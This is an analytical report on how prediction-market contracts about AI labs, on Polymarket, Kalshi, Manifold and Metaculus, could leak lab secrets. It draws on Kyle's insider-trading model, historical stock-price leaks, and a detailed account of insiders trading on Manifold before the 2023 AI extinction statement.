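# Prediction markets as leak channels for confidential information from AI labs

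## What prediction markets show and what AI labs keep secret

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The two biggest, Polymarket and Kalshi, offer contracts on elections, sports, and AI labs, which are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People bet on when OpenAI will release its next model, whether Anthropic will sell shares to the public, and whose system will top a coding test at the end of the year.

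Some of the people who could place these bets work at the labs and already know all or much of the answer. They are insiders, people who hold confidential information because of a job, a contract or another trusted position. An insider's trade leaks information if outsiders can use it to infer some of what the insider knows, which may be possible. How much leaks depends on how the market works and on which secrets people can bet on.

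### How an event contract works

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* sets the exchange's standard terms for bets on AI launches. Each contract pays $1 if a named organisation releases a named model to the public before a named date, and nothing otherwise. A release to only some paying customers counts, but a closed beta does not. The lab is the "source agency", so Kalshi settles the bet on the lab's own releases.

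Suppose the contract on a launch before 1 March trades at 30 cents. A buyer risks 30 cents to win 70, and breaks even on average if the chance of a launch is 30%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, so traders read the price as an implied probability of about 30%. An employee who has seen on the launch calendar that the launch is scheduled before 1 March can expect a profit of 70 cents per contract, less some allowance for the date slipping.

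Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as a percentage. If the highest bid is 34 cents and the lowest offer is 40, the site shows 37%, although nobody is offering to trade at that price. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which may be old in a quiet market. Traders bet against each other rather than against the platform, so whatever an insider wins, another trader loses. For example, when one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, Polymarket turns their combined dollar into one Yes token and one No token.

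Market depth is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, sellers offer 5,010 contracts at 74 cents and buyers bid for 75,000 at 71 cents. A trader could push the price up by spending about $3,700 to buy every contract offered at 74 cents, but would have to sell 75,000 contracts to push it down.

Many AI contracts are traded far more thinly than that. Orrery's *Will any Anthropic Claude model score at least 50% on the FrontierMath*, which tracks a Polymarket contract on a test of hard mathematics problems, showed a price of 46 cents on 25 April 2026, up 8.5 points in a day. Traders had exchanged $29 over that day, and about $2,100 in orders remained unfilled. Since the displayed price is usually the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, someone could have shifted it just by placing or withdrawing an order.

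A contract's resolution decides whether the event happened and who is paid, under rules set in advance. Because of these rules, a trader who has the facts right can still lose. Accrue reproduces the terms of Polymarket's December 2025 contracts on the day OpenAI would release a "new frontier model". GPT-5.2 would count as the successor to GPT-5.1, but a cheaper "mini" version or one specialised for coding would not, so an employee had to know both the date and what kind of product was coming. Struct, a data service for Polymarket, gives the rules for a contract on an unreleased xAI model. The model's score on a public leaderboard decides the bet, and if no score appears within seven days of the launch, the contract resolves to No, however good the model is.

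### Four platforms

Kalshi and Polymarket both use real money and an order book, and both control what people can bet on. Dune's *Prediction Markets*, a survey by a blockchain data company, describes Kalshi's contracts as fully permissioned and approved by a regulator, and Polymarket's list as curated. Kalshi's release terms set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member on each contract, while Polymarket has no limit on trade size. Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and then settles them on a public blockchain, which matters a great deal for leaks.

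Manifold is a play-money market. According to Manifold, its currency, mana, cannot be converted to cash, and users compete for prestige. When the site launched, James, one of its founders, said it differed from the older platforms because anyone can create a market and the creator decides how it resolves.

Metaculus is often listed with prediction markets, but it says it is ultimately not one. Users enter probabilities and buy no shares. The site publishes a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, and administrators decide the outcomes. A confident insider on Polymarket can move the price further by putting in more money, whereas an insider's forecast on Metaculus is one entry in the median and will barely move it if many others have answered.

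### How private knowledge enters a price

The standard account of how an insider's knowledge gets into a price comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. The model has a single insider, who knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. It also has noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and market makers, who take the other side of all the orders and set the price. The market makers see only the total of the orders and cannot tell the insider's from the rest. Competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of the value, given that total. In the version with one round of trading, the result is a straight line:

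p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the insider's order, u is the combined order of the noise traders, and λ (lambda) is the price change per contract of net buying. A small λ means a deep market.

An insider who knows the true value v and buys x contracts expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. The λx term is there because buying more raises the price of the whole order. The profit is largest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ, and an order of that size moves the price, on average, halfway from p₀ to v. The market makers know that an insider is trying this and set λ to σᵥ/2σᵤ, where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the value as they see it beforehand and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders.

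*Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of university lecture notes on Kyle's model, shows that the variance of the asset's value halves once the market makers have seen the orders. In this sense, half of the private information reaches the price.

If a contract on a model launch trades at 50 cents, and pays $1 or nothing with equal chance, σᵥ is 50 cents. If the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, λ is 0.50/2,000, or $0.00025, so 40 contracts of net buying raise the price by a cent. An employee who knows that the launch will go ahead buys 0.50/(2 × 0.00025) = 1,000 contracts. The resulting price also depends on the noise traders' orders.

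| Noise traders' net order | Total order | Price | Employee's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1,000 | 0 | 50 cents | $500 |
| None | 1,000 | 75 cents | $250 |
| Buy 1,000 | 2,000 | $1.00 | $0 |

The average profit is $250. Had the employee bought 500 contracts, or 1,500, it would have been $187.50, and at 2,000 it would have been zero. So greed does not pay, and the employee stops with the price, on average, at 75 cents. (Kyle assumes that the value follows a bell curve. An event contract pays all or nothing, so the straight line is an approximation here, and a large enough order would send the price above $1.)

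The employee profits most in the top row, where the price has not moved and the public has learned nothing. An insider's profit on each contract is the difference between the price and what the contract eventually pays, so it depends on knowing something the public does not. Even at 75 cents, an observer can infer little from the price, because noise traders would push it that high about one time in six with no insider present.

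More noise trading does not help the observer either. With ten times as much, the employee buys 10,000 contracts and makes $2,500 on average, but the average price is still 75 cents. In general, Kyle writes, doubling the noise trading doubles the insider's profits and has no effect on prices.

When trading goes on over many rounds, the insider splits up the order, and the price gradually comes to reflect everything they know by the end of trading. The public may therefore not get all the information until the company announces the launch anyway. Full revelation also depends on the insider knowing when trading will end. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* studies an announcement at a random time and finds that the insider then has no urgency to use up their information and may never fully reveal it. An employee who knows that a model is finished, but not when the company will announce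 it, is in roughly that position.

Real labs differ from Kyle's model in at least two ways. The model has a single insider, whereas hundreds of people at a lab may know a launch date. Each has a reason to buy before the others do, which should make the price accurate sooner. But they could also lose their jobs for trading, which should make them trade less than Kyle's insider would.

*ForesightFlow* (2026), a framework for scoring information leakage, estimates λ on Polymarket by fitting the line "price change = λ × net flow + noise" to trades, where net flow is purchases minus sales. A high λ is consistent with informed trading, but a nearly empty order book would also produce one. The estimate also requires knowing whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) compared Polymarket's public order-book feed with the blockchain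 record and found that directions inferred from the feed were right only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one week of data, switching to the correct directions reversed the sign of λ in 60% of the busy markets that Dubach could compare, so anyone relying on the feed in those markets could have concluded that buying pushed prices down.

### Price, trades and the question itself

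Someone trading on a lab's confidential information can move a prediction market's price. Anyone can see the change, but the price doesn't show who traded or why.

The trades themselves can reveal more. *Kyle Meets Friedman* distinguishes information that leaks through an investor's effect on the price from information that leaks because the investor has to disclose the trade's size. Polymarket's blockchain in effect imposes disclosure on every trader. Dubach notes that each entry identifies both parties to a trade and which of them initiated it, but only by their wallets, the pseudonymous cryptocurrency accounts that the platform uses. The record is also complete, and *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) collects 1.2 billion trades in 1.3 million markets from November 2022 to April 2026.

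In the top row of the example, the price stays at 50 cents and reveals nothing, but anyone reading the blockchain can see that one wallet bought 1,000 contracts. Kyle's insider can hide because the market makers see only totals. On Polymarket, the insider has to hide behind a pseudonym or spread the purchase over several, which conceals less. The suspicion around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launch in December 2025 began with trades of this sort by four accounts. The Information reported that they made over $13,000 together.

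A market's question can leak information before anyone trades on it. If a person opens a market on whether a lab will announce a project with a particular code name by Friday, every reader learns the code name and a possible date. This is easy on Manifold, where creators need no one's permission. On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, but moderators review it first. On Kalshi and Polymarket, an employee could at most suggest one. Manifold creators cannot cash out, so they are more likely to leak this way through carelessness or for fun than for money. These leaks are hard to recognize because most people who open markets are merely curious, and a good guess looks the same as a leak.

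### Which lab secrets have a contract

Labs guard several kinds of information that a bettor might want. Release dates lose their value soonest, because they become public on launch day. Labs also guard staff and corporate decisions, such as dismissals, funding and stock-market listings. Information about the capabilities of unreleased models often consists of test scores that the lab has and the public will see later. The research methods behind those scores can stay valuable to competitors for years. Anthropic redacted much of the evaluator METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's research because of the risk of speeding up other developers. Labs also hold safety test results and incident reports, only some of which they publish.

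A sample of contracts that were live at some point between April and November 2026 covers these kinds very unevenly, but it covers release dates well. PolymarketScan's *GPT-6 released by…?* and Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* track the same set of bets, which has a separate contract for each deadline. Even these bets are small compared with the December 2025 contracts on OpenAI's release day, which drew $10.1 million according to Accrue, $9.2 million of it on the single date of 11 December.

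Among corporate decisions, Anthropic's stock-market listing attracted the most contracts. Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* covers the date, and its *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the valuation, which depends on investors as much as on insiders. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) describes Kalshi's own contracts on the announcement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) describes a stranger contract. Whether to pause training is an internal decision that could well depend on safety, and it is the closest thing to a safety secret in the sample.

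Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* concerns a secret that officials would know first, though the lab might also hear of it early. The word "another" refers to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended in June 2026, three days after announcing it, because of US export controls.

There are many contracts on AI capabilities, but most compare companies. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* is typical. An xAI employee who knows how good the company's next model is still does not know what Google has. Insiders face the same limit with a Kalshi contract on which company will lead the LiveBench coding test on 31 December, which the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 covered in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Traders put Anthropic near 60%, while a panel of eight forecasters gave it a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven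 of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model under its Codex coding brand, and OpenAI's staff would have known whether one was coming.

Contracts about a single lab's score, such as the FrontierMath one or Struct's listing on the debut of OpenAI's next model, match one lab's secret much more closely. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as smart as a person, within the following year. Such a contract is unusual because it tracks the company's willingness to make the announcement.

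| Kind of secret | Contract | Source and date (2026) | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | GPT-6, four deadlines | PolymarketScan, 13 May | varies | $288,150 in total |
| Release date | GPT-6, ten deadlines | Orrery, 25 August | varies | $16,300 in a day |
| Corporate decision | Anthropic IPO valued at $1.50–1.75 trillion | Polymarket, 4 November | 66% | $67,976 (all bands: $319,365) |
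| Corporate decision | Anthropic announces IPO by year end | EconoTimes, on Kalshi, 19 October | 75% | not reported |
| Corporate decision | Anthropic pauses training by end of October | 24/7 Wall St., on Polymarket, 10 October | 40% | not reported |
| Government decision | US removes another Anthropic model | Orrery, early July | 31% | $10,400 |
| Capability, one lab | Claude scores 50% on FrontierMath | Orrery, 25 April | 46% | $29 in a day |
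| Capability, one lab | OpenAI's next model debuts at 1500 or more | Struct, 27 April | 22% | $7,330, period unstated |
| Capability, several labs | Anthropic leads LiveBench coding | 商傳媒, on Kalshi, 27 August | about 60% | not reported |
| Capability, several labs | xAI has the best model at end of December | Orrery, 29 July | 3% | $29,700 in total |
| Incident | Fewer than two ChatGPT outage days in May | Polymarket, 13 May | 30% | $15,400 |
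| Research methods | none in the sample | | | |
| Safety test results | none in the sample | | | |

The sample does not include every contract, so contracts on research methods or safety tests may exist. They are probably rare, because a contract needs a public fact to settle it, and a training technique that a lab never publishes does not provide one. This reasoning applies less clearly to safety tests, because labs publish some results and an exchange could write a contract on a published score. The only contract on incidents in the sample counts outages, which users notice for themselves.

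Prediction markets also give insiders less incentive to reveal capabilities than launch dates. In Kyle's model, an insider's profit is proportional to market depth, so an employee gains most by trading on launch dates, which have the busiest markets. Someone at Anthropic who knew the FrontierMath result in April could have traded against only about $2,100 of waiting orders, a small reward for risking a job. Thin markets can still be accurate. Across Polymarket as a whole, *Polymarket-v1 Database* finds lower forecasting errors where the gap between bids and offers is wider, and attributes this to specialists who trade in niche markets. Whether that holds for contracts on AI labs is an open question.

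Even if no contract covers a secret directly, trading on it can move the price of a contract on a related event. 商傳媒 reports that Google DeepMind delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model was struggling to meet internal performance targets. An employee who knew about the shortfall could have sold contracts on an early release, which would have lowered their price. Outsiders would have seen from the price that a delay had become more likely, but not whether the cause was weak performance, a failed safety test or a change in the marketing plan.

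## Stock prices that gave away the hydrogen bomb's fuel and secret coup plans

Outsiders have sometimes worked out a secret, even a technical one, from the price of something related to it. In the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, but its engineers would not tell him, so he looked at share prices.

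### Alchian's lost memo

Alchian had a list of candidate metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up their producers in a government yearbook, then phoned a broker for the companies' share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's stock stood out. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and a day or two later the head of RAND told him to suppress it. In the introduction to Alchian (2006), *Choice and cost under uncertainty*, the editor Daniel Benjamin writes that somebody confiscated every copy and, as far as anyone can determine, destroyed them.

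Only Alchian's memory remains. In an essay in the same book, he recalled that the stock rose from about $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, that he wrote the memo in January, and that the bomb test followed in February.

He was right about the metal. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb to run on solid lithium fuel. After the fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, US officials offered specialists to treat the crew but would not reveal what the fallout contained, in case the Soviets learned about the lithium. (The Soviets had tested a lithium bomb of their own the previous August.)

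Alchian was wrong about either the prices or the dates. In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) redid the study with daily closing bids from the *Wall Street Journal* for 1953 and 1954. He left out companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse, which were too large and diversified for one metal to matter much, and kept one producer for each of Alchian's four metals.

| Date | Lithium Corp. share price | Event |
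|---|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 | |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | Low for the year |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 | |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.875 | Last trading day before Castle Bravo |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 | Nine days after the press reported a hydrogen blast |
| 31 March 1954 | $11.375 | |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | |

If Alchian wrote the memo in early January, the stock had by then recovered from a bad September to roughly its price at the start of the year. The $13 price he remembered came three weeks after the test. He may have written the memo later than he thought, but then newspapers could have identified the fuel before he did. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the Lithium Corporation as one of the metal's producers.

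Newhard takes the price as evidence that private knowledge was spreading. The stock beat the other three and the Dow Jones index in every month from November 1953 to June 1954 except December. It gained 461% over 1954, while the others gained 61% to 64% and the Dow 43%. Some people had reason to expect more demand for lithium. According to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that separated lithium for the bomb programme, Atomic Energy Commission officials visited right after the Soviet test to ask how to speed up the work. But makers of greases and ceramics were also buying more lithium, and this was publicly known.

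### Testing for an abnormal price move

An event study is a test of whether a price moved abnormally around a particular event. The analyst estimates how a stock normally behaves, usually from an earlier period, and subtracts that from what it actually did:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βMₜ)

Here Rₜ is the stock's return in week t, Mₜ is the market's return, α is the stock's usual drift and β is how strongly the stock follows the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns, ARₜ, over several weeks. If the weekly noise has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in a sum over n weeks has a standard deviation of σ√n, and a sum about twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

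*Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) ran this test on the months Alchian described, using January to July 1953 as the normal period. For Lithium Corp., α was −0.48% a week and σ was about 4.4%. Over 16 weeks the noise is 4.4 × √16, or about 18%, so the cumulative return has to reach about 35% to stand out. Because the stock had drifted down during the normal period, a flat price in a flat market would have counted as an abnormal gain of nearly 8% over those 16 weeks.

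The result is fragile. In the simplest version, which ignores the market, Lithium Corp.'s return became significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so into mid-December. With the market adjustment, only one week passed in the weekly data, though the daily data held up for longer. Ending the normal period in June instead of July also weakened the finding. When Struby added the rest of 1954 to the baseline, the returns were generally insignificant until late March, after the test. (The added months may themselves contain the market's reaction to the bomb, which would hide the effect.)

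Inside knowledge of the company's earnings could also explain the rise in its share price. On 30 November the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for nine months, up from 3 cents a year earlier. Someone who had seen the accounts had as good a reason to buy in mid-November as someone who knew about the bomb, and the price would look the same either way.

### Secret coup authorizations

Declassified files allow a much better test, because they give the days when officials made secret decisions. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) looked for CIA attempts to overthrow governments that had seized property from publicly traded companies. They found the necessary files for five countries: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The sample has 22 events, most of which are approvals by a head of government or an intelligence chief, or budgets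 of at least $1 million. Cancellations are included with the opposite sign.

A successful coup would probably return the seized property, so a company that had lost more should gain more from a leak. Dube and colleagues measured each company's exposure as the value of its seized assets divided by its market value. For a hypothetical company that was fully nationalized, with an exposure of 100%, they estimated an abnormal return of 9.4% over the four days starting with an authorization (standard error 2.7 points) and 13.4% over 16 days. Real companies had an average exposure of 17.9%, so their shares rose by only about 1.6% in four days.

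| Country | Secret decisions | Return over 4 days | Return over 16 days | Decisions above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | 5 | 22.7% | 25.8% | 3 |
| Guatemala | 4 | 16.5% | 18.6% | 3 |
| Iran | 3 | 7.4% | 20.2% | 0 |
| Chile | 4 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2 |
| Cuba | 6 | −1.4% | 1.5% | 0 |

The returns are for a fully nationalized company. The last column counts the decisions after which the actual companies' four-day return was higher than 90% of the four-day returns in a quiet period before the seizures.

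Public news could have caused these rises if officials tended to approve coups in eventful weeks. Dube and colleagues therefore dropped every day on which the *New York Times* mentioned both the country and its leader. This removed over two-thirds of the data, including all of Congo's, and the four-day estimate rose to 12.5%. An industry boom is also an unlikely explanation, since similar companies in the same industries gained a statistically insignificant 0.7%. The stocks were not already climbing in the 20 days before a decision, either. When the economists moved all the decision dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction, no shifted date gave a significant return or one above 4%.

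The cancellations are perhaps the most convincing check, because a general upward trend would not make prices fall after them. After officials secretly called off an operation, a fully nationalized company's stock fell by 11.7% in four days.

Cuba is the exception, most likely because the plan was already public. The press had covered the preparations for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion so thoroughly that President Kennedy complained that Castro didn't need spies because he could read the newspapers. Traders may also have doubted that the invasion would work, but some must have thought it could, because the estimated return for a fully nationalized company was about −5% on the day after the invasion failed.

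The study cannot identify who traded, but secret information could have reached traders in many ways. For example, Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had once sat on the board of United Fruit, the main company that stood to gain.

### The Challenger crash

Traders can also identify the cause of an event that everyone has seen. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 am on 28 January 1986, and a presidential commission did not blame the seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets until June. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) found that Morton Thiokol's shares fell by 11.86% on the day of the explosion, while those of the other three main contractors fell by 2% to 3%. Morton Thiokol depended more on NASA for its sales, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%.

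The first half hour was much less clear. Rockwell fell by 6%, Lockheed by 5% and Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, by 8.5%. At 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sellers so outnumbered buyers. The stock had fallen by only about 1% by then, and it reopened about 6% down. The halt was a better clue than the size of the falls, because someone who blamed the company with the biggest fall shortly after noon would have picked Martin Marietta.

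Engineers at Morton Thiokol had known about the seals and argued against launching that morning. Yet Maloney and Mulherin could not find an informed seller. The company's registered insiders reported no trades that day, and the law did not require engineers or junior managers to report theirs. Together, everyone who sold before the trading halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses.

### Misleading price rises

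All these cases look better in hindsight. People still tell the story of Alchian's memo because he was right, but they don't collect memos that picked the wrong metal. In March 1954, shares in the thorium producer, Metal Hydrides, rose by 19.6%, and shares in the thallium producer, American Smelting, rose by 14.7%. Without Lithium Corp. on the list, Alchian could easily have picked thorium.

The coup study allows a rough count of false alarms. Suppose a reader at the time had suspected a coup whenever a company's four-day return beat the 90th percentile. Eight of the 22 secret decisions (36%) would have set off this alarm, compared with 10% of ordinary periods, but ordinary periods far outnumber secret decisions. The Guatemala data cover 1,234 trading days, or about 308 four-day periods. The alarm would have gone off for three of the four decisions there and for about 30 periods with no secret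 decision, so the reader would have been right about one time in eleven.

In Congo, where the decisions came closer together, there would have been three real alarms and about ten false ones. In Iran there would have been no real alarms and about 20 false ones. These figures assume the stocks were no more volatile than in the quiet period used for comparison. If they were more volatile, there would have been more false alarms.

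The study is strong evidence that classified information reached the market, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used prices to detect a coup in advance. Dube and colleagues knew the dates from the files, while someone watching prices in 1954 would have had to guess them.

### What carries over to AI labs

Each of these secrets affected the value of an asset that people could trade. Each also involved only a few candidates: about four metals, the companies that a particular government had expropriated, or four shuttle contractors. The assets traded enough for their prices to respond, though Lithium Corp., which traded over the counter rather than on a main exchange, only just did.

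Contracts on AI launches meet the first condition better than any of these stocks did. United Fruit's shares rose only about 2.4% after an authorization because Guatemala was a small part of its business. A contract on a launch date depends only on the launch, just as a Polymarket contract on a military strike depends only on the strike. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, are more like DuPont's, since one model's release date accounts for little of their value.

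For some secrets, it is easy to get a short list of possible answers. A set of GPT-6 contracts with different deadlines provides one, as does a set of contracts on which company will lead a coding test. Research methods usually have no such list, and often no traded asset tied to them. The hydrogen bomb needed a great deal of lithium, so its designers' choice of fuel mattered to a small company with traded shares. A new way of training a model may need only the chips and data that a lab already buys, in which case no supplier's profits would reveal it, just as they would not reveal a failed safety test.

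Only the busiest AI contracts, such as those on OpenAI's December 2025 release day, have enough trading for anyone to infer a leak from the price. In a market as thin as the FrontierMath one, a single person trading on a whim can move the price as much as a leak would.

Readers of AI contracts have one advantage over Alchian because they soon find out whether they were right. A launch contract usually resolves within weeks or months, whereas the CIA's files stayed secret for decades. Anyone can therefore go through past contracts and count how many sudden price rises were followed by a launch and how many were not.

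## The 2023 market that leaked the AI extinction statement

In May 2023, people who worked in AI bet on a secret that staff at several labs shared. Some of them later explained what they had known and how they had traded. Nobody has given such an account of the trading in Lithium Corp. or United Fruit shares, so this case shows in much more detail how a price comes to reflect secret information, and how insiders can keep most of that information out of it.

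The secret was a one-sentence open letter that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS first shared the statement with a few well-known experts. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees also signed, so a few hundred people probably knew about it before publication.

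The main account of the betting comes from Manifold, the play-money platform that hosted it. The writer spoke to some of the traders and to Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. Manifold had an interest in making the market look impressive and its own handling of it look reasonable, though the account also apologises to CAIS and includes much that is unflattering. Anyone could check the trades, because Manifold displays who made each one. But the evidence for what the traders knew, and when, is mostly their own word, and they had just spent a week misleading everyone else in the market.

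### From 50% to 10% and back

On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether there would be another well-recognized letter or statement on AI risk by the end of May, June or July. (In March, more than 1,000 technologists had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest models.) According to Manifold, Quinesweeper already knew that a statement was being prepared.

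Every market on the site started at 50%. Traders soon pushed the May market down to 10%, which was sensible because they had no evidence that a major statement was coming in the next ten days or so. Only one person, Firstuserhere, bought Yes on the first day. Firstuserhere worked on AI, but most users knew them simply as a keen bettor. The market was so thin that bets of about 300 mana, or $3, made the price spike, and each time other traders pushed it back down. On 21 May Quinesweeper started buying too, and both placed larger and larger orders.

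A few users wondered about insider trading, while others suspected fraud. Quinesweeper had never run a market before and would decide the outcome himself, so he could have been buying a lot of Yes shares with the intention of ruling in his own favour. Until Manifold promised to correct any false ruling, the price reflected the chance that he would cheat as well as the chance of a letter.

Three much better-informed traders joined the market on 23 May and bought heavily. One of them, Hyperion, had seen the letter, the list of signers and the release date, and had told the other two, Mkualquiera and Dmayhem93. Hyperion later said that the people betting against them then put the market on the site's front page, and that its popularity grew rapidly.

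Firstuserhere also learned more as the market grew. He told Manifold that at first he had reason to suspect a letter but knew nothing about its date, so he felt comfortable telling other users that he had no inside information. Then he saw from the list of trades that some of the traders were former colleagues who were likely to know. He asked them privately, and they confirmed the letter and its planned date. He stopped commenting but did not retract his denial, and he kept buying.

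For much of the last week, the price hovered around 50%. On the morning of 30 May it was 59%. At 10:06 Katja Grace, who writes about AI, made her first trade and raised the price to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

Grace told Manifold that she had signed the statement earlier and had heard a rumour that it would come out at 2 am her time, which was 10 am in Britain. She said she stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as she saw the statement go public. If so, she used inside information to know when to look, but bet on something that anyone could have read by then. Her purchase looks on a price chart like a leak that came 24 minutes early, but the 33-point jump revealed no secret. The people who were trading on confidential information had left the price close to even.

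### How the insiders hid

The site displayed every trade under a username, so the insiders could not hide that they were buying, though they could hide how sure they were.

Firstuserhere told Manifold that a few of the traders had agreed not to push the price above 55%. A winning Yes share bought at 55% makes a profit of 82%, while one bought at 90% makes only 11%. By agreeing on a ceiling, the group stopped racing each other to buy and behaved more like the lone insider in Kyle's model. But in the final couple of days, another trader saw Firstuserhere buying at up to 70%.

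Firstuserhere built up his shares with large limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a chosen price. An ordinary large bet on Yes would have raised the price at once. A limit order to buy Yes at 50% waits until somebody's bet on No would push the price below 50%, then takes the other side of that bet. The insider's holding grows while the price stays flat. Other users could see the waiting order in the order book, but the price chart gave them no reason to look there.

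A trader called Mira at first made money from the price swings without betting on the answer. Mira placed limit orders on both sides, for example to buy Yes when the price fell to 40% and No when it rose to 60%. Each share in this example costs 0.40 mana, so a pair of Yes and No costs 0.80 and pays 1 whatever happens. These trades also helped to steady the price. Near the end, Mira privately confronted Firstuserhere, then dropped the strategy and put more than 150,000 mana, about $1,500, into Yes.

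Hyperion's group also used the comments as cover. It began pasting the same block of text under the market, and other users joined in, thinking the joke was to buy a few Yes shares and paste the text themselves. Mkualquiera and others then started making memes. Manifold thought this worked surprisingly well. Some users came to believe that no statement existed and that the price was high only because people were having fun.

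In Kyle's terms, the joke drew in noise traders. Each user who bought Yes for a laugh made the informed purchases less conspicuous. The trick suited Manifold, whose *Community FAQ* warned that users often goof around with bets they do not expect to win. Manifold could not tell whether the group wanted cheap shares or was trying to protect CAIS from a leak it had helped cause.

A statement published in May would also count as one published by the end of June or July, so someone who knew the date could buy Yes in all three markets and win all three bets. An outsider watching those purchases could tell that a letter was probably coming, but not easily when. Spreading the bets lowered the return, because mana spent on a July share at 90% earned far less than mana spent on a May share at 50%. The concealment may also have been partly accidental. Firstuserhere had told other users that he was splitting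 a budget across the markets to learn how to do it, and Manifold accepted that this was true.

### A forecaster who spotted the insiders and lost

Jack, whom Manifold calls its top trader and forecaster, had no inside information himself but was 95% sure that somebody was trading on it. He studied the trades and concluded that Firstuserhere was relying on gossip and on watching people who knew more, which was close to the truth in the early days.

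Jack then tried to work out the date from the prices Firstuserhere was paying, which were up to 90% in the June and July markets but only 30% to 40% in the May one. Someone who knew the letter was due in May should have been willing to pay nearly as much for May shares, so Jack inferred that the insiders expected a letter but were unsure of the timing. By 29 May, the day before the release, he put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%, and by the end of June or July at 90% to 95%.

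This was good reasoning about a trader who did not know the date, but by then Firstuserhere knew it. Insiders were deliberately keeping their bids low, and Jack mistook this for doubt.

He bought No in the May market and Yes in the other two, and sized his bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's funds to stake given the price and one's own estimate. If the market stands at m and a trader thinks the true chance is q, then:

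stake on No = (m − q)/m, if q is below m

stake on Yes = (q − m)/(1 − m), if q is above m

The May market stood at 59% shortly before the release. Considering that market alone, the Kelly formula implies that a trader who puts the probability at 55% should bet 4/59 of their funds, or about 7%, on No, while one who puts it at 90% should bet 31/41, or about 76%, on Yes. Like a fully informed trader, Jack believed that a letter was coming and that insiders were buying, but he was wrong about when, so following the formula put him on the losing side. He lost a sizable amount of mana in the May market and won some of it back in June and July.

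Jack also noticed that he could easily fill large orders for No in the May market, while hardly anyone would sell him Yes in the other two. In a market with insiders, an easy fill is a warning sign, because the trader on the other side may be an insider. Jack wrote afterwards that he probably should have raised his estimate further. He also opened a new market on whether he would come to believe that the letter markets had been priced rationally. He resolved it at 80%, because he thought the June and July prices had been reasonable and the May price too low.

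### The request to delete the market

CAIS learned of the market and privately asked Quinesweeper to delete it. He sold his Yes shares, which visibly lowered the price. On 23 May he asked Manifold whether the markets could "be deleted at the request of an organisation". Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets for information security reasons, and suggested ways to make this one less noticeable. CAIS never contacted Manifold directly, and Manifold learned which organisation was involved only after the statement was public.

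Quinesweeper unlisted the May market so that only people with the link could reach it, but it was already trending. He hid some of the comments, although anyone could still read them with a click. Manifold had mentioned this option and warned that it might backfire. He also changed his username, which had been his real name. Other users found all this very strange. They began discussing the market and sharing links to it on Manifold's chat server, which defeated the purpose of unlisting it. They also looked more closely at the remaining buyers, especially Firstuserhere, who held the most Yes shares.

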